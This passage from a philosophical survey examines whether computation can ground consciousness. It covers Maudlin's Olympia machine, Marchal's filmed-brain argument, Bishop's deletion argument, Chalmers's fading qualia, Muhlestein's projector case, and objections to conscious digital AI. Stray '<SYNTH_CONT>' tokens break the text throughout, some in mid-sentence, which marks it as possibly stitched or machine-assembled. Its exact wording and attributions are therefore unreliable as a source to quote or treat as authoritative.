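Suppose this program is the one for a toothache. When both troughs are full, Olympia goes through the right states, and it would have followed the table whatever the troughs had contained. According to the sufficiency condition, Olympia has a toothache. But physically, an arm just slides along, some latches open and some water drains away.

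If we remove the copies of Klara and run the arm again, the same things happen. But without the copies, the arm would have treated the troughs the same way whatever they contained. Maudlin says it therefore computes at most a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. By the necessity condition, the arm alone has no toothache. So Olympia's toothache must depend on copies of Klara that stand still throughout the run, which contradicts the supervenience thesis.

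The same construction works for any program and any run of limited length, however complicated Klara is.

### Doubts about the construction

Maudlin's argument depends on the arm's activity being too trivial to count as a computation. Jesse Mazer questioned this in a 2009 exchange with Bruno Marchal, a Brussels researcher who has a related argument. Because pipes connect some of the troughs, the arm can change a trough before reaching it. Different programs need different pipes, so their runs have different patterns of cause and effect among the events that actually occur. Mazer suggested defining causal structure by these patterns. It would consist of which facts about the run follow from which others, given the laws that govern the system, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. On this definition, the arm's activity might have a nontrivial causal structure.

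The arm may well have some structure of this kind, but it is not the program's. In the example, Klara drains A because both troughs were full, whereas the arm, however the pipes are arranged, drains it because somebody attached a rod to the plug.

Another doubt concerns Olympia as a whole. Scurfield (2005), in *Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, pointed out that the backup machines need not be copies of Klara. They could be more arms, one for each course the run might have taken. For instance, an arm that leaves A full could replace the copy waiting in One. Olympia would then be much like the table of stored answers, since no part of it would work anything out, and it would be reasonable to deny that Olympia runs Klara's program.

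Chalmers's stricter definition might support this denial, and might even exclude Olympia in its original form. He requires the parts of a machine's state to be in separate physical regions, but the position of Olympia's single arm represents Klara's entire state, just as a single wheel represented both bits of the counter. A builder could give each part of the state its own arm, with sensors that start a copy of Klara whenever one arm's position doesn't match the others. Maudlin did not design such a machine, and it would need far more idle machinery than Olympia, but the definition seems to allow it. Ordinary machines also have idle parts, so excluding Olympia would not explain how cutting the idle wire in a lever machine could remove an experience.

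### Is the physical activity the same?

A computationalist could accept the supervenience thesis but deny that the arm's activity is the same with and without the copies of Klara. Different counterfactuals are true in the two cases, so the physical processes may differ too. Maudlin objects that anyone could rescue any theory this way. Someone who thought the mind was a nonphysical substance could also declare that every change in that substance was a change in physical activity.

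His example is a pinball table on which a ball, released from the same place at the same speed, always follows the same path. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, it still follows that path, and a physicist would explain its motion in the same way. Removing the pins changes where the ball would have gone if we had released it differently, but it does not seem to change what the ball is doing.

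Someone might suspect that a change as drastic as removing all the copies of Klara affects the arm somehow, so Maudlin also describes changes that are as slight as possible. In one, we hang a second block, a thin piece of metal, between the gear teeth of each copy without letting it touch anything. If a float ever pulled out the wooden block, the gears would hit the metal and jam. In the actual run, the wooden blocks stay in place and the metal touches nothing. But the copies can no longer take over from the arm, so Olympia no longer runs the program, and the computationalist has to say that the toothache has gone.

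In the other case, we run Olympia again and again while the chains slowly rust. Eventually they become so weak that they would snap before pulling out a block. Nothing pulls on the chains during a run, so the first run after that point looks exactly like the one before it. The computationalist has to say that a toothache came with every earlier run but not with this one.

### Why the argument needs the counterfactual requirement

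Maudlin assumes that counterfactuals matter to computing, although Olympia can look like an argument against that idea. If a machine only had to pass through the right states in the right order to run a program, the arm alone would already be running it, and adding the copies of Klara would not change what Olympia computes. Accepting this weaker requirement would remove the contradiction but leave no answer to Putnam's clock. In *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, Klein also reads Maudlin as presupposing that suitable counterfactual restrictions defeat triviality arguments.

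Maudlin relies heavily on the counterfactual requirement in his discussion of a story by Arnold Zuboff. In the story, someone cuts the connections between a brain's neurons and gives each neuron a cartridge that makes it fire at the right moments. The neurons could then be scattered across the universe and still fire in the original pattern. Maudlin thinks this does not threaten computationalism. In the intact brain, neuron B would not have fired if neuron A had not. After the change, B's cartridge would have made it fire regardless, so the scattered neurons no longer run the brain's program. Maudlin therefore thinks counterfactuals capture what matters in a brain better than the pattern of firing alone, but he objects that they are still not enough, because idle machinery can supply them. Bishop, by contrast, concludes that counterfactuals cannot count at all.

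### From toothaches to intelligence

One could give up a computational theory of consciousness and keep a computational theory of intelligence, understanding or meaning. These three seem more like dispositions than an experience such as a toothache does, and a system's dispositions do depend on its idle parts.

Maudlin does not think this retreat works, because a disposition shows itself in particular acts. If having a certain program makes a system intelligent, then solving a problem by running that program should count as solving it intelligently. We can build an Olympia whose arm movement is the stretch of the program that solves the problem. Olympia would then solve it intelligently when the metal blocks are out of the way, but stupidly, with the same movements, if we moved the blocks a few centimetres. Another Olympia could write a sentence and mean it, then write it again in the same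 way and mean nothing.

This is less persuasive than the argument about toothaches. We often judge an act partly by what else the person could have done. If one pupil has memorised the answer to a single sum and another can add, they may write the same digits, but only the second is using an ability to add. Still, the pupils' brains presumably do different things as they write, whereas the two Olympias do the same thing. Maudlin can say that we care about the pupils' other possible answers because they are evidence of how each pupil reached this one.

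Functionalism, the broader view that mental states depend on how a system is organised, attracted many people because it considers the causes of a system's behaviour and not just the behaviour itself. The stopped copies of Klara play no part in producing Olympia's behaviour, so Maudlin thinks that computationalism, which began as a version of functionalism, departs from functionalism's main insight.

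Maudlin argues that the mistake is to abstract one step too far from the brain. If we replace neurons with silicon chips, and then replace the chips with tanks that send each other pulses of water, the parts still act on one another. A purely computational description leaves out even this interaction. On that description, a slack chain "transmits information" from a float to a copy of Klara merely because it would have pulled if the water had been different, while an equally slack but rusty chain transmits none. The argument does not rule out consciousness in a brain made of silicon or water tanks.

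Maudlin allows that running the right kind of program may be necessary for a mind. He ends by adding the condition that the physical activity itself must directly support the counterfactuals. Olympia fails this condition because one part of the machine is active while another part makes the counterfactuals true. Barnes, Hardcastle and Klein later developed this idea in different ways.

### Letting idle parts matter

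A computationalist can also give up the supervenience thesis, the claim that present activity determines present experience, and accept that idle parts matter. Experience, like the table a machine implements, would still depend on how the machine is built.

At least one prominent theory of consciousness already counts idle parts. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) notes that integrated information theory, which bases consciousness on a system's whole structure of causes and effects, includes inactive elements as well as active ones. The paper also notes that an inactive unit can carry information, as an artificial neuron does when it does not fire. This second point is little help with the metal blocks, because a silent neuron can carry information only if what happens next depends on its silence, and nothing in Olympia's run depends on whether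 the gears would jam.

Maudlin replies that giving up the thesis leaves the influence of an isolated block as mysterious as before, and he applies the point to brains. Suppose a future instrument records every neuron in someone's brain during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. A researcher would surely infer that the person had the same experience both times. But suppose that between the two periods somebody cut a synapse, a connection between neurons, that played no part in the recorded activity. The cut changes what the brain would have done in other circumstances. A computationalist therefore has to consider that the person may have been conscious during the first period but not during the second.

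A computationalist can reply that cutting a single idle synapse might change nothing. Maudlin himself expects that infinitely many programs would each be enough for consciousness, and the brain may still run one of them after the cut. But if someone kept cutting idle connections, the brain would eventually stop running any such program, and the same neural firing would no longer come with an experience.

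The person could not report the loss either, because the same neurons fire and so the same words come out. No recording of brain activity made at the time could reveal it. When activity is held fixed, then, neither reports nor recordings could ever support the view that idle connections matter, though this does not refute the view. Campero and colleagues cite Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have become active, not mechanisms that would have stayed idle anyway. That fits the supervenience thesis, but it shows only that changing the activity can remove experience, which both sides accept.

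Maudlin adds that computationalists cannot comfortably abandon the thesis because they rely on a similar intuition. They often ask us to imagine replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips, one at a time, and expect us to agree that the person's mind would survive as long as the same signals passed between the parts. Maudlin argues that if a piece of metal that touches nothing can remove a toothache, we cannot be sure what replacing the brain's wiring would do. Computationalists have a good answer to this. A chip that works as a replacement for a neuron preserves what the neuron *would* have done as well as what it did, while the metal block changes what Klara would have done.

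Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, considers using the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics to make the idle parts matter. According to this interpretation, other possible courses of events take place in other branches of reality. In some of these branches the troughs hold different water and the copies of Klara run, so the copies are not idle in reality as a whole, and a metal block would jam gears that actually turn. The toothache in this branch would then depend on events in branches that have no influence on it, which is hardly easier to accept than its depending on a motionless block. Standish does not think the proposal saves the ordinary combination of computationalism and materialism, because he thinks a different argument of Marchal's rules out that combination if reality has so many branches.

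### Marchal's film

Marchal independently found a similar conflict and presented it in Toulouse in 1988, the year before Maudlin's paper appeared. He resolves it by keeping computationalism and giving up the idea that experiences depend on physical events. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Marchal (2004) builds three assumptions into computationalism. The first is that, at some level of detail, a doctor could replace a person's brain with a digital copy without the person noticing any change. The others are that all general-purpose digital computers can simulate one another and that truths of arithmetic hold independently of people and the physical universe.

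Marchal (2008), in *MGA 2*, sets out the central thought experiment. Alice has an artificial brain built from NOR gates, simple components that switch on only when both their inputs are off. She is asleep and dreaming that she is talking to a caterpillar on a mushroom. The dream lets us ignore inputs and outputs. The experiment then goes like this:

1. Lay Alice's gates out flat between two sheets of glass, with beams of light in place of wires. Fill the gap with a special material, so that light falling on the path between two gates sets off the beam that belongs there.
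2. Save the state of the brain at the start of the dream, let the dream run and film the whole pattern of light.
3. Run the dream again from the saved state with some of the gates broken. Project the film onto the glass, exactly in position, so that it sets off the beams that the broken gates fail to produce. The pattern of light is the same as before.
4. Repeat this with more and more broken gates, until none of them works and there is only a film of the activity of Alice's brain.

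If Alice's dream depends on the physical activity, and the activity stays the same, she should still be dreaming at the end. Marchal (2008) argues in *MGA 3* that this is absurd. Nobody needs to watch the film. We can cut a hole in the screen without affecting what happens around it, and the hole can grow until no screen is left. He thinks the same applies to holes in the film itself, so the dream would depend on projecting an empty film.

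Marchal also imagines mounting the frames beside a railway line, with a lamp behind each, so that passengers on a passing train see a moving picture. The train could be empty, so neither it nor the lamps are needed. Alice's dream would then depend on a row of motionless pictures. Marchal concludes that an experience belongs to a type of computation rather than to any physical process, that this type of computation exists in arithmetic whether or not anything carries it out, and that we should explain the physical world in terms of such computations.

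Someone who thinks computing requires counterfactual structure can object as soon as the first gate breaks. Suppose both inputs to that gate are off during the dream. A working gate would switch on, and the film shows its beam lit. If one of the inputs had been on, a working gate would have stayed off, but the film would have lit the beam anyway. The patched brain therefore no longer runs Alice's program, and computationalism gives no reason to think she is still dreaming.

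Marchal expects this objection and answers it with Maudlin's technique of adding idle machinery that would take over if anything were different. He maintains that the film argument is complete without Maudlin. But the argument seems to need the idle machinery to meet this objection, and it then faces the same dispute about whether such machinery can matter.

Kory Heath, in a reply to Marchal, described a version that shows how gradual the change is. Imagine that conscious creatures live in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. We run the grid once and store the result. Then we run it again, calculating half the cells by the rule and copying the other half from the stored record. Every cell does what it did before, but a creature may now have a brain that is half calculated and half copied. Heath thought the creatures were conscious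 if we calculated every cell and not if we copied every cell, and he asked what we should say about this creature. The copied cells would not respond to any change in their neighbours, so it is clear how a strict counterfactual requirement applies to the program. It is much less clear what the requirement implies about the creature's experience.

Brent Meeker raised a separate objection to the railway step, that it cuts a process into frozen moments and assumes that these slices preserve everything that matters. In Alice's working brain, the state of the gates at one moment causes their state at the next. The frames of a film do not cause one another, and Marchal himself says that the film lacks this kind of causality. Anyone who thinks, as Maudlin does, that experience requires active parts to affect one another can therefore deny that the film dreams and still hold that experience is physical.

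Standish objects that the film has to come from somewhere. If Alice's dream had been different, the recording would have been different too, so the two are connected. He concludes that the dream belongs only to the original computation and that replaying the film does not produce it again at a new time and place. However, Marchal's earlier version of the case has no recording. Instead, stray rays do the work of the broken gates by an enormous coincidence. Standish's objection depends on where the film came from, so it does not apply to this version.

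In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) says that he is assuming computationalism, not defending it, and acknowledges that a convinced materialist could take his result as a reason to reject it. His own solution preserves the importance of counterfactual structure because a type of computation includes all its untaken branches, so no idle machinery has to supply them. But computationalists wanted to use what Sam's brain and a rock each physically carry out to explain why the brain has a toothache at 12:05 and the rock does not. On Marchal's view, the toothache is no longer linked to anything that happens in Sam's brain at 12:05.

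### How serious an objection it is to conscious AI

Campero and colleagues classify fourteen objections to the possibility of consciousness in digital AI systems, without taking a side. They sort each objection by whether it concerns a system's inputs and outputs, its algorithms or its physical implementation, and give it a degree of force from 1 to 3. Degree 1 objections are directed at the claim that computational organisation determines consciousness, but leave open whether digital systems could be conscious. If correct, a degree 2 objection would make digital consciousness unlikely in practice, and a degree 3 objection would make it impossible.

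They treat counterfactual structure and triviality as a single objection about physical implementation, and give it degree 1. They give integrated information theory degree 3 because some of its supporters think it rules out consciousness in digital computers. The lower degree suits Maudlin's argument, which allows that a silicon machine could be conscious if its activity has the right causal organisation.

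Combining counterfactual structure with triviality is less apt. Campero and colleagues recognise that the worry about consciousness would remain even if philosophers settled the triviality problem. A stricter counterfactual requirement also helps against triviality but can make idle machinery matter more.

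## The view that only what actually happens can matter

Maudlin used idle machinery to challenge computationalism. Some critics draw the broader conclusion from cases like his that what a system experiences at a time depends only on what actually happens in it at that time, so unrealised possibilities make no difference. One could similarly hold that a system carries out a computation whenever it goes through the right states. Maudlin accepts something close to the claim about experience but rejects the one about computation.

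In 2002, Bishop argued, without relying on strange machinery, that only what actually happens can matter to experience. He starts with a robot controlled by an ordinary computer and removes, one at a time, the things it would have done but never does. He claims only that a rock can match the trace of one run, not that it satisfies the whole machine table of the robot's program. He then argues that nothing beyond the trace could matter to what the robot experiences.

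### A machine with a known input

Bishop borrows a simple machine from Alan Turing. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a brake holds it, and a lamp lights in only one of the wheel's three positions. The machine table has two entries for each position, one for the brake on and one for the brake off.

Suppose we know that the brake will stay off throughout the period we are considering. Starting from position 1, the wheel goes through 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 1. If the brake stays on, the wheel remains at 1. Either way, the states form a single sequence with no branches, and Putnam's method can match a counter, such as a car's milometer, to that sequence, just as it matched the clock to the three-state cycle.

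Chalmers had already agreed that machines without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Bishop thinks a machine whose input we know in advance is just as simple, but knowing the input does not change the machine. Even if nobody touches the brake all day, the wheel would have stopped if somebody had. The example shows that a single run has a simple structure, which Chalmers never denied. Bishop still needs a reason to think that the rest of the table makes no difference to experience.

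### Deleting what the robot never does

Bishop's first robot, R1, runs a program that reproduces in fine detail the organisation of a system known to be conscious. We grant, for the sake of argument, that R1 is conscious too. It looks at a red square that never moves and repeatedly reports the square's colour. A second robot, R2, gives the same reports, but gets its states from a rock or some other open system through Putnam's mapping. According to the counterfactual requirement, only R1 experiences anything. Bishop then turns R1 into a copy of R2:

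1. List the transitions that R1's program makes while the robot looks at the square.
2. Find a point at which the program could have gone another way on a different input, and delete a sequence of transitions that it did not take. The branch becomes a plain step to the next state.
3. Do the same at another branch, and continue until there are no branches left.

For example, the odd/even machine from earlier never uses its entries for 0 on the input 1, 1, 1. We can first change S2 to output "Even" and move to S1 whichever button someone presses, and then change S1 to always output "Odd" and move to S2.

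| Machine | On 1, 1, 1 | On 1, 0, 1 | On 0, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Odd, Even, Odd | Odd, Odd, Even | Even, Odd, Even |
| S2 without its branch | Odd, Even, Odd | Odd, Even, Odd | Even, Odd, Even |
| Neither state with a branch | Odd, Even, Odd | Odd, Even, Odd | Odd, Even, Odd |

The outputs on 1, 1, 1 never change, although the last machine no longer responds differently to different buttons. Bishop's robot likewise says "red" throughout.

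If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must either stop at a single deletion or fade over many. In both cases, it changes because somebody removed instructions that the robot was never going to follow. Bishop finds this implausible and concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. Since any open system could supply R2's states, every open system would then have that experience too. This is panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in matter, and Bishop takes it as a reason to reject functionalism.

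Even if the deletions don't change the experience, getting from the stripped robot to the rock takes another step. The last machine in the table still has a lever, and each press still moves the machine to its next state. No such mechanism links the rock's states as states of the program. They are linked only by a mapping that someone drew up to fit the run. Bishop takes this step by appealing to the principle that hardware does not matter to a computation, whether the processor is made by Intel or built from toilet rolls. But that principle applies to systems that carry out the same computation, and he and Chalmers disagree about whether the rock does. A critic could accept every deletion and still say that the stripped robot is conscious and the rock is not.

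### Chalmers's argument in reverse

Bishop modelled his argument on the fading qualia argument, which Chalmers had used to defend computationalism. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. Chalmers, whom Mallah (2009) quotes at length in *The partial brain thought experiment*, imagines gradually replacing someone's neurons with silicon chips that do the same job. If the final system is not conscious, then consciousness either vanishes suddenly or fades. Chalmers thinks it would be bizarre for one neuron to make the difference between rich experience and none. If consciousness fades, then a person partway through the replacement, Joe, says he sees bright red but experiences only a tepid pink. Joe is conscious and reasons perfectly, yet he is wrong about everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this implausible too, and concludes that the chips preserve experience.

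Bishop's intermediate robots also keep reporting bright red. If Joe is implausible, a robot that makes these reports while its experience fades seems implausible too. The reasoning that was supposed to show that materials do not matter would then show the same about counterfactuals.

In a reply on his website, Chalmers points out that the deletions, unlike the chips, gradually turn the robot into a "wind-up" system, which can go through only one run. This plausibly destroys its beliefs. Joe was a problem because his beliefs were intact and false. If a robot's beliefs disappear along with its experience, it isn't out of touch with itself in the way Joe is. So Chalmers denies that the intermediate robots keep the cognitive states on which his own argument relied.

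This has some independent support, because beliefs do seem to be partly dispositions. Someone who believes that a square is red would deny that it is green if asked, and the fully stripped robot could not answer. Mallah considers the reply reasonable but incomplete. Suppose the deletions affect the parts of the robot that handle vision but not the parts that hold its beliefs about its own experience. The robot still believes that it sees bright red. Chalmers must accept either that it does see bright red, although its visual system has lost its untaken branches, or that a rational believer can be badly wrong about its own experience. Mallah adds that someone who thinks only neurons can support consciousness could similarly reply that the chips destroy Joe's beliefs while preserving his behaviour.

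Bishop also argues that insensitivity to input cannot matter in itself. Suppose a fault leaves a permanent image of a red square in R1's frame store, the memory that holds the picture from its camera. R1 now reports red whatever is in front of it. But its program is unchanged and reads the same data as before, so its experience should be the same too. Chalmers replies that what matters is whether the system's *cognitive processes* could have gone differently. A blind person does not respond to light but can still think different thoughts. Chalmers compares an ordinary person, a blind person and a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states, and finds it most plausible that only the humanoid lacks consciousness.

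Chalmers is right about the frame store. If it had held a green square, R1 would have reported green, and this remains true after the fault. The humanoid is weaker evidence because something has to push its brain through the series. It may therefore differ from an ordinary person in what actually happens as well as in what would have happened.

Chalmers concedes that it may be hard to see how an untaken branch could affect an experience. But he thinks it is just as hard to see how *any* physical property could, and that laws connecting experience to dispositions need not be stranger than other laws connecting it to the physical world. This reply suits a dualist like Chalmers, who thinks such laws are additional to the laws of physics. It is less useful to a computationalist who takes experience to be a physical process and has no additional laws to appeal to.

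### Are counterfactuals physical?

Chrisley (2006), in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, defends computationalism on physicalist terms. He reads Bishop as arguing that a computationalist who relies on counterfactuals gives up physicalism, because two systems could then differ in experience without differing physically. Chrisley answers that ordinary causal explanation in physics depends on what would happen under other conditions. An engineer explaining why a bridge is safe, for example, has to talk about loads it may never carry.

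He also argues that systems with different counterfactuals must differ in some of their actual properties. This is true of Bishop's robots, because deleting the instructions changes the part of the robot's memory that held them. But nothing reads that part during the run, so someone who agrees with Bishop will ask why the difference should matter, just as Maudlin asked about the pins that a pinball never touches.

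Chrisley also objects that Bishop's argument proves too much. If untaken transitions could not matter, computational states could not explain anything, even about computing. A calculator that displays 42 whichever keys we press gives the right answer to 6 × 7, but it isn't multiplying, and this seems to be because it would also have displayed 42 for other multiplications.

Bishop could accept this point about multiplication, which is partly a matter of ability, and still maintain his claim about experience. His argument is therefore more persuasive about experience than about computing. However, Chrisley suggests how abilities might be part of experience too. On one theory of perception, seeing an object partly consists in expecting how it would look if one moved. Chrisley understands this expectation as a disposition to produce the state that would match the new sensation. If that is right,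 some untaken branches are part of the experience of seeing, although it does not follow that all of them are.

### Woody and the projector

Bishop's deletions alter the robot's program, so a critic can say that the altered robot is a different kind of machine. Muhlestein's *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (2013) describes a way to remove counterfactuals without removing or disabling any part of the computer.

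He imagines a complete emulation of the brain of a volunteer called Woody, running on an enormous array of cells that follow the rules of the Game of Life. Each cell has a light, detectors that pick up light from its eight neighbours, and a logic unit that sets whether its own light is on at the next clock tick. The light will be on if exactly three neighbours are lit, unchanged if exactly two are lit, and off otherwise. The experimenters ask Woody whether he is conscious and whether he smells anything, and supply the inputs for a scent of roses. He answers that he is conscious and smells a lovely rose. Any random numbers come from a stored table, so the experimenters can reset the array and repeat the run exactly.

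The experiment has four steps:

1. Film the pattern of lights during the run.
2. Reset the array to its starting state.
3. Start the run again with the same inputs.
4. While it runs, project the film onto the array, so that each frame falls exactly on the matching pattern.

Some of the projector's light scatters into the neighbouring detectors, so if the film lights a cell, the cell's neighbours will register it as on even if it is off. The array can therefore no longer respond properly to different inputs, and the pattern would soon break down after any change. But with the original inputs, the film and the cells always agree, so every detector registers what it registered before and every logic unit follows its rule.

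Muhlestein keeps the total brightness the same to deal with the objection that the projector's light is itself a physical change. Without the projector, each cell shines at four times the level that its neighbours need to detect it. With the projector, the cell and the film each supply twice that level, so either source would be enough alone.

In Marchal's similar experiment with Alice, the film replaced broken gates. No cell is broken in Muhlestein's experiment, so he avoids the objection that a recording has replaced the computer. If Woody smelled roses during the first run, it is hard to believe that he stops smelling them when the projector is turned on.

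Muhlestein then adds a device that compares the incoming inputs with the original ones and switches off the projector if they differ. The array can now respond correctly to any input, so the counterfactual requirement implies that Woody is conscious again. But while the inputs match, the device only monitors them. The experimenters could even replace it with a promise to switch off the projector before they change the inputs, and Woody's consciousness would then depend on whether they keep that promise.

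Muhlestein challenges defenders of the requirement to say how the array could detect that its counterfactuals were missing. They do not have to answer, because a system can have a property without detecting it, as a glass is fragile without containing a fragility detector. The cells also work differently in one respect when the projector is running. During the first run, whether a neighbour registered light depended on whether the cell was on. With the projector running, it does not, because the film would have lit the neighbour's detector even if the cell had been off. Someone who thinks causes must make a difference to their effects could say that the projector has changed what actually happens between the cells, not only what would have happened.

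A computationalist can also agree that Woody is still conscious. Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, discusses a computer in a "straightjacket", an external monitor that would force the computer back into a fixed sequence of states if it ever departed. The computer never does, so the monitor never acts. The two together can go through only that sequence, but the computer by itself is normal. Mallah's solution is to leave the monitor out of the system and treat its actions as inputs to the computer. The computer then carries out a computation closely related to the original, and presumably has the same experience.

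The same solution seems to work for Woody. If we count the projector's light as an input to the array, the array would still have followed its rules with the projector off, so neither the film nor anyone's promises can remove his consciousness. But it is hard to say which computations are related closely enough. Mallah rejects a row of switches that merely happens to show the right answer, even if a man could come by and correct it for other inputs, but he gives only examples and no general rule. The solution also does not help with Bishop's robot, because the deletions alter the computer itself, so we cannot exclude the change by drawing the system's boundary more narrowly.

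### A brain with parts missing

Mallah answers Bishop by attacking the reasoning behind gradual-replacement arguments in general. He accepts their assumptions that the rest of the brain goes on working as before, that the person cannot notice any change, and that consciousness does not vanish suddenly. But he denies that a person's experience must be unchanged if they cannot notice a change in it.

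He supports this with a case in which we remove parts of a brain without replacing them. By extraordinary luck, the remaining parts receive exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent. They therefore behave as they would have in the intact brain and never register the loss. Eventually only a few cells are left, and these are too simple to have the person's original experience. If the experience also cannot disappear all at once, it must become more and more partial without the person noticing.

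Mallah illustrates this with addition. An intact brain thinks that 23 plus 45 equals 68 and that it did not need to carry a one. If the part that handles the units digits is missing, the remaining brain might think "2_ plus 4_ equals 6_" and also that it did not need to carry. It believes it has added two-digit numbers because the signals from outside indicate that nothing is wrong.

We can then fill the gaps with inert parts that send the right signals but cannot support consciousness. The normal parts are in the same condition as before, so their consciousness should be just as partial. Mallah thinks Bishop's series of robots works the same way, with fixed sequences gradually replacing parts that can respond to their inputs. Experience could shrink along the series even though the robot's reports stay the same.

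This does undermine the inference from unchanged reports to unchanged experience. But Bishop's conclusion also rests on the fact that the deleted transitions were never going to occur. In Mallah's case, removing part of the brain removes the activity that would have taken place there, whereas all the activity of the run remains when Bishop removes an untaken branch. Someone who thinks that only actual events matter can therefore agree that the partial brain loses experience but deny that the robot does. Treating a part with a fixed sequence as equivalent to a missing part assumes that counterfactuals matter, which is the point in dispute.

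Mallah also replies to the intuition that idle parts cannot matter. Idle parts still obey the laws of physics, even when the forces on them cancel out, so they always have if-then properties. But this is equally true of an idle part that someone has jammed, and the reply doesn't explain why experience should require the particular if-then properties in a machine table.

Mallah accepts that, on his answer, computationalists can no longer use fading qualia to argue that a silicon brain would be conscious. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, considers the fading qualia argument the best one for the claim that consciousness does not depend on what a system is made of, but thinks that one can resist it. If one can, Bishop's version cannot rely on the plausibility of the original.

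### What happens to recordings

If only actual events matter, and computing is just going through the right states, then a recording of a computation is as much a computation as the original. The film of Woody's lights goes through the same pattern as the array. A computationalist who accepted both claims would have to say that the film smells roses whenever someone plays it, and would have no answer to Putnam's clock argument.

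Bishop and Muhlestein avoid this by rejecting computationalism. Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, argues that computation is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition unless panpsychism is true, and suggests thinking of cognition in terms of communication and interaction instead. This replaces one metaphor with another, and we still need an account of which physical systems have experiences.

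Muhlestein would look for the basis of consciousness in the physical components of the brain themselves, not in the computational states they represent. It is then no longer a problem that Woody seems equally conscious with the projector on or off, because he may not be conscious in either case. Muhlestein recognises that people would find it hard to believe that something that talked exactly like a person might not be conscious, and might want to give it full rights. If Woody invites you to have your brain scanned and destroyed so that you can join him, Muhlestein advises you to accept only if the nature of consciousness is clearly understood and the offer includes any hardware that consciousness requires.

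Maudlin also rejects computationalism but allows that silicon could be conscious, while Marchal keeps computationalism and gives up the idea that experience has a physical basis. Mallah objects that Marchal's solution does not help anyone who thinks counterfactuals cannot matter. If computations exist in arithmetic, so do sequences of states that lack the right counterfactuals, and Marchal would still need a way to tell the two apart.

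Those who think experience depends on actual physical activity also have to say which activity matters. Muhlestein mentions a variation in which the experimenters cut the power to some of Woody's cells and let the projector light them, so that their neighbours respond as before. In another, they cut the power to every cell that stays dark throughout the run. Neither variation changes the pattern of light, but both stop some logic units from working. If experience depends on the light, Woody's is unaffected, but if it depends on the work of the logic units, switching off a cell that never lights up could change it, because that cell's logic unit was computing that the cell should stay dark.

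Bishop's last robot still seems odd if we reject computationalism. If the robot has the kind of physical activity that consciousness requires, and the deletions leave that activity unchanged, then it must go on seeing red after it has lost the ability to respond to anything else. Muhlestein admits that it may seem absurd to attribute consciousness to a system without counterfactual sensitivity, much like attributing it to the images of actors on a cinema screen.

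## The view that the active parts must themselves carry the counterfactuals

This view keeps the counterfactual requirement but counts only counterfactuals that hold because of the parts active during the run. It is a middle position between making a toothache depend on motionless metal blocks and treating a film as equal to the computation it records. Maudlin ended his paper by suggesting a condition like this as an addition to computational theories. Some of his critics think computing already requires it. If they are right, Olympia does not compute and so is not a counterexample to computationalism.

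The active parts of the lever machine carry some of its counterfactuals but not others. When someone presses 1, the lever moves from left to right. If the lever had started on the right, the same press would have moved it to the left, using the same parts. But the effect of pressing 0 instead would have depended on a wire that carries no current during the run.

### Inputs as active causes

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that an input to a computation has to be an active cause of it. Olympia does not meet this condition. In the three-step run, Klara drains A because of what it has read, but Olympia's arm drains A because of a rod that the builder attached beforehand, and only the builder took the contents of the troughs into account. If Olympia isn't computing, computationalism gives us no reason to think it has a toothache, so there is no toothache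 for the copies of Klara to add or remove.

But the water in B does have some influence on the arm. If B had been empty, its float would have dropped, and a copy of Klara would have stopped the arm. If a cause is anything without which the effect would not have happened, then the water is one of the causes of the draining. Barnes's condition therefore depends on the word "active", because the water sets nothing in motion and only prevents something that would have stopped the arm.

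It would be too strict to exclude every case in which an absence acts as a cause, because ordinary computers rely on such causes. The NOR gates in Alice's artificial brain, for example, switch on when both their inputs are off, so they respond to the absence of a signal. A better distinction is whether the same mechanism responds in both cases. In Klara, one mechanism responds to both a full trough and an empty one, and enters a different state for each. In Olympia, a full trough leaves the arm to carry on as it would have anyway, while an empty one starts a different machine.

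Even with this distinction, the condition does not help with ordinary idle parts. Pressing 1 actively moves the lever whether or not somebody has cut the wire behind the 0 button. We can use the condition to exclude Olympia, but not to decide whether cutting the wire could remove a toothache.

### Multiplying by zero

In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle accuses Maudlin of confusing an algorithm with the particular computations a machine performs. Her example is a machine made of tanks and a hose, in which water levels represent numbers and an empty tank represents zero. The machine multiplies pairs of numbers, but every pair it receives happens to include a zero. The answer is always zero, so the machine only ever has to knock out stoppers and let water drain away.

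Someone who came across this machine might think it was computing a constant function. To multiply other pairs, it would need more tanks and floats, which would never move. Maudlin's reasoning would then apply to multiplication too. The machine would multiply only because of idle tanks, although multiplying is supposed to depend on what the machine is doing at the time. Hardcastle doesn't think we should conclude from this that a computational theory of multiplication is impossible.

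Hardcastle's solution is to compare consciousness with multiplication. Multiplying two particular numbers depends only on present activity, whereas running a multiplication program also involves calculations that never take place. Similarly, a particular conscious state depends only on present activity, but a conscious *system* also requires that other inputs would have produced other conscious states. Olympia's arm can therefore have the toothache without being a conscious system. Likewise, Hardcastle says that if the wind briefly blew leaves into a pattern mimicking her brain state on waking, the leaves would have the experience without being a conscious system.

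The comparison with multiplication is weaker than it looks, because we have a strong reason to think that a toothache depends only on present activity but no such reason for multiplying. We can therefore easily accept that whether a machine is multiplying depends partly on idle tanks. The solution also gives up Maudlin's necessity condition, since the leaves carry out no interesting computation. Counterfactuals then help determine which program a system is running but not what it feels, which is close to Bishop's view about experience. If a momentary pattern of leaves is enough for an experience, it is also hard to deny that a wall with the right pattern of molecules has one.

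### Dispositions

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, sums up the conflict: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." He tries to resolve the conflict by basing implementation on dispositions. On his theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, which are the properties it has because of how it is in itself, regardless of its surroundings.

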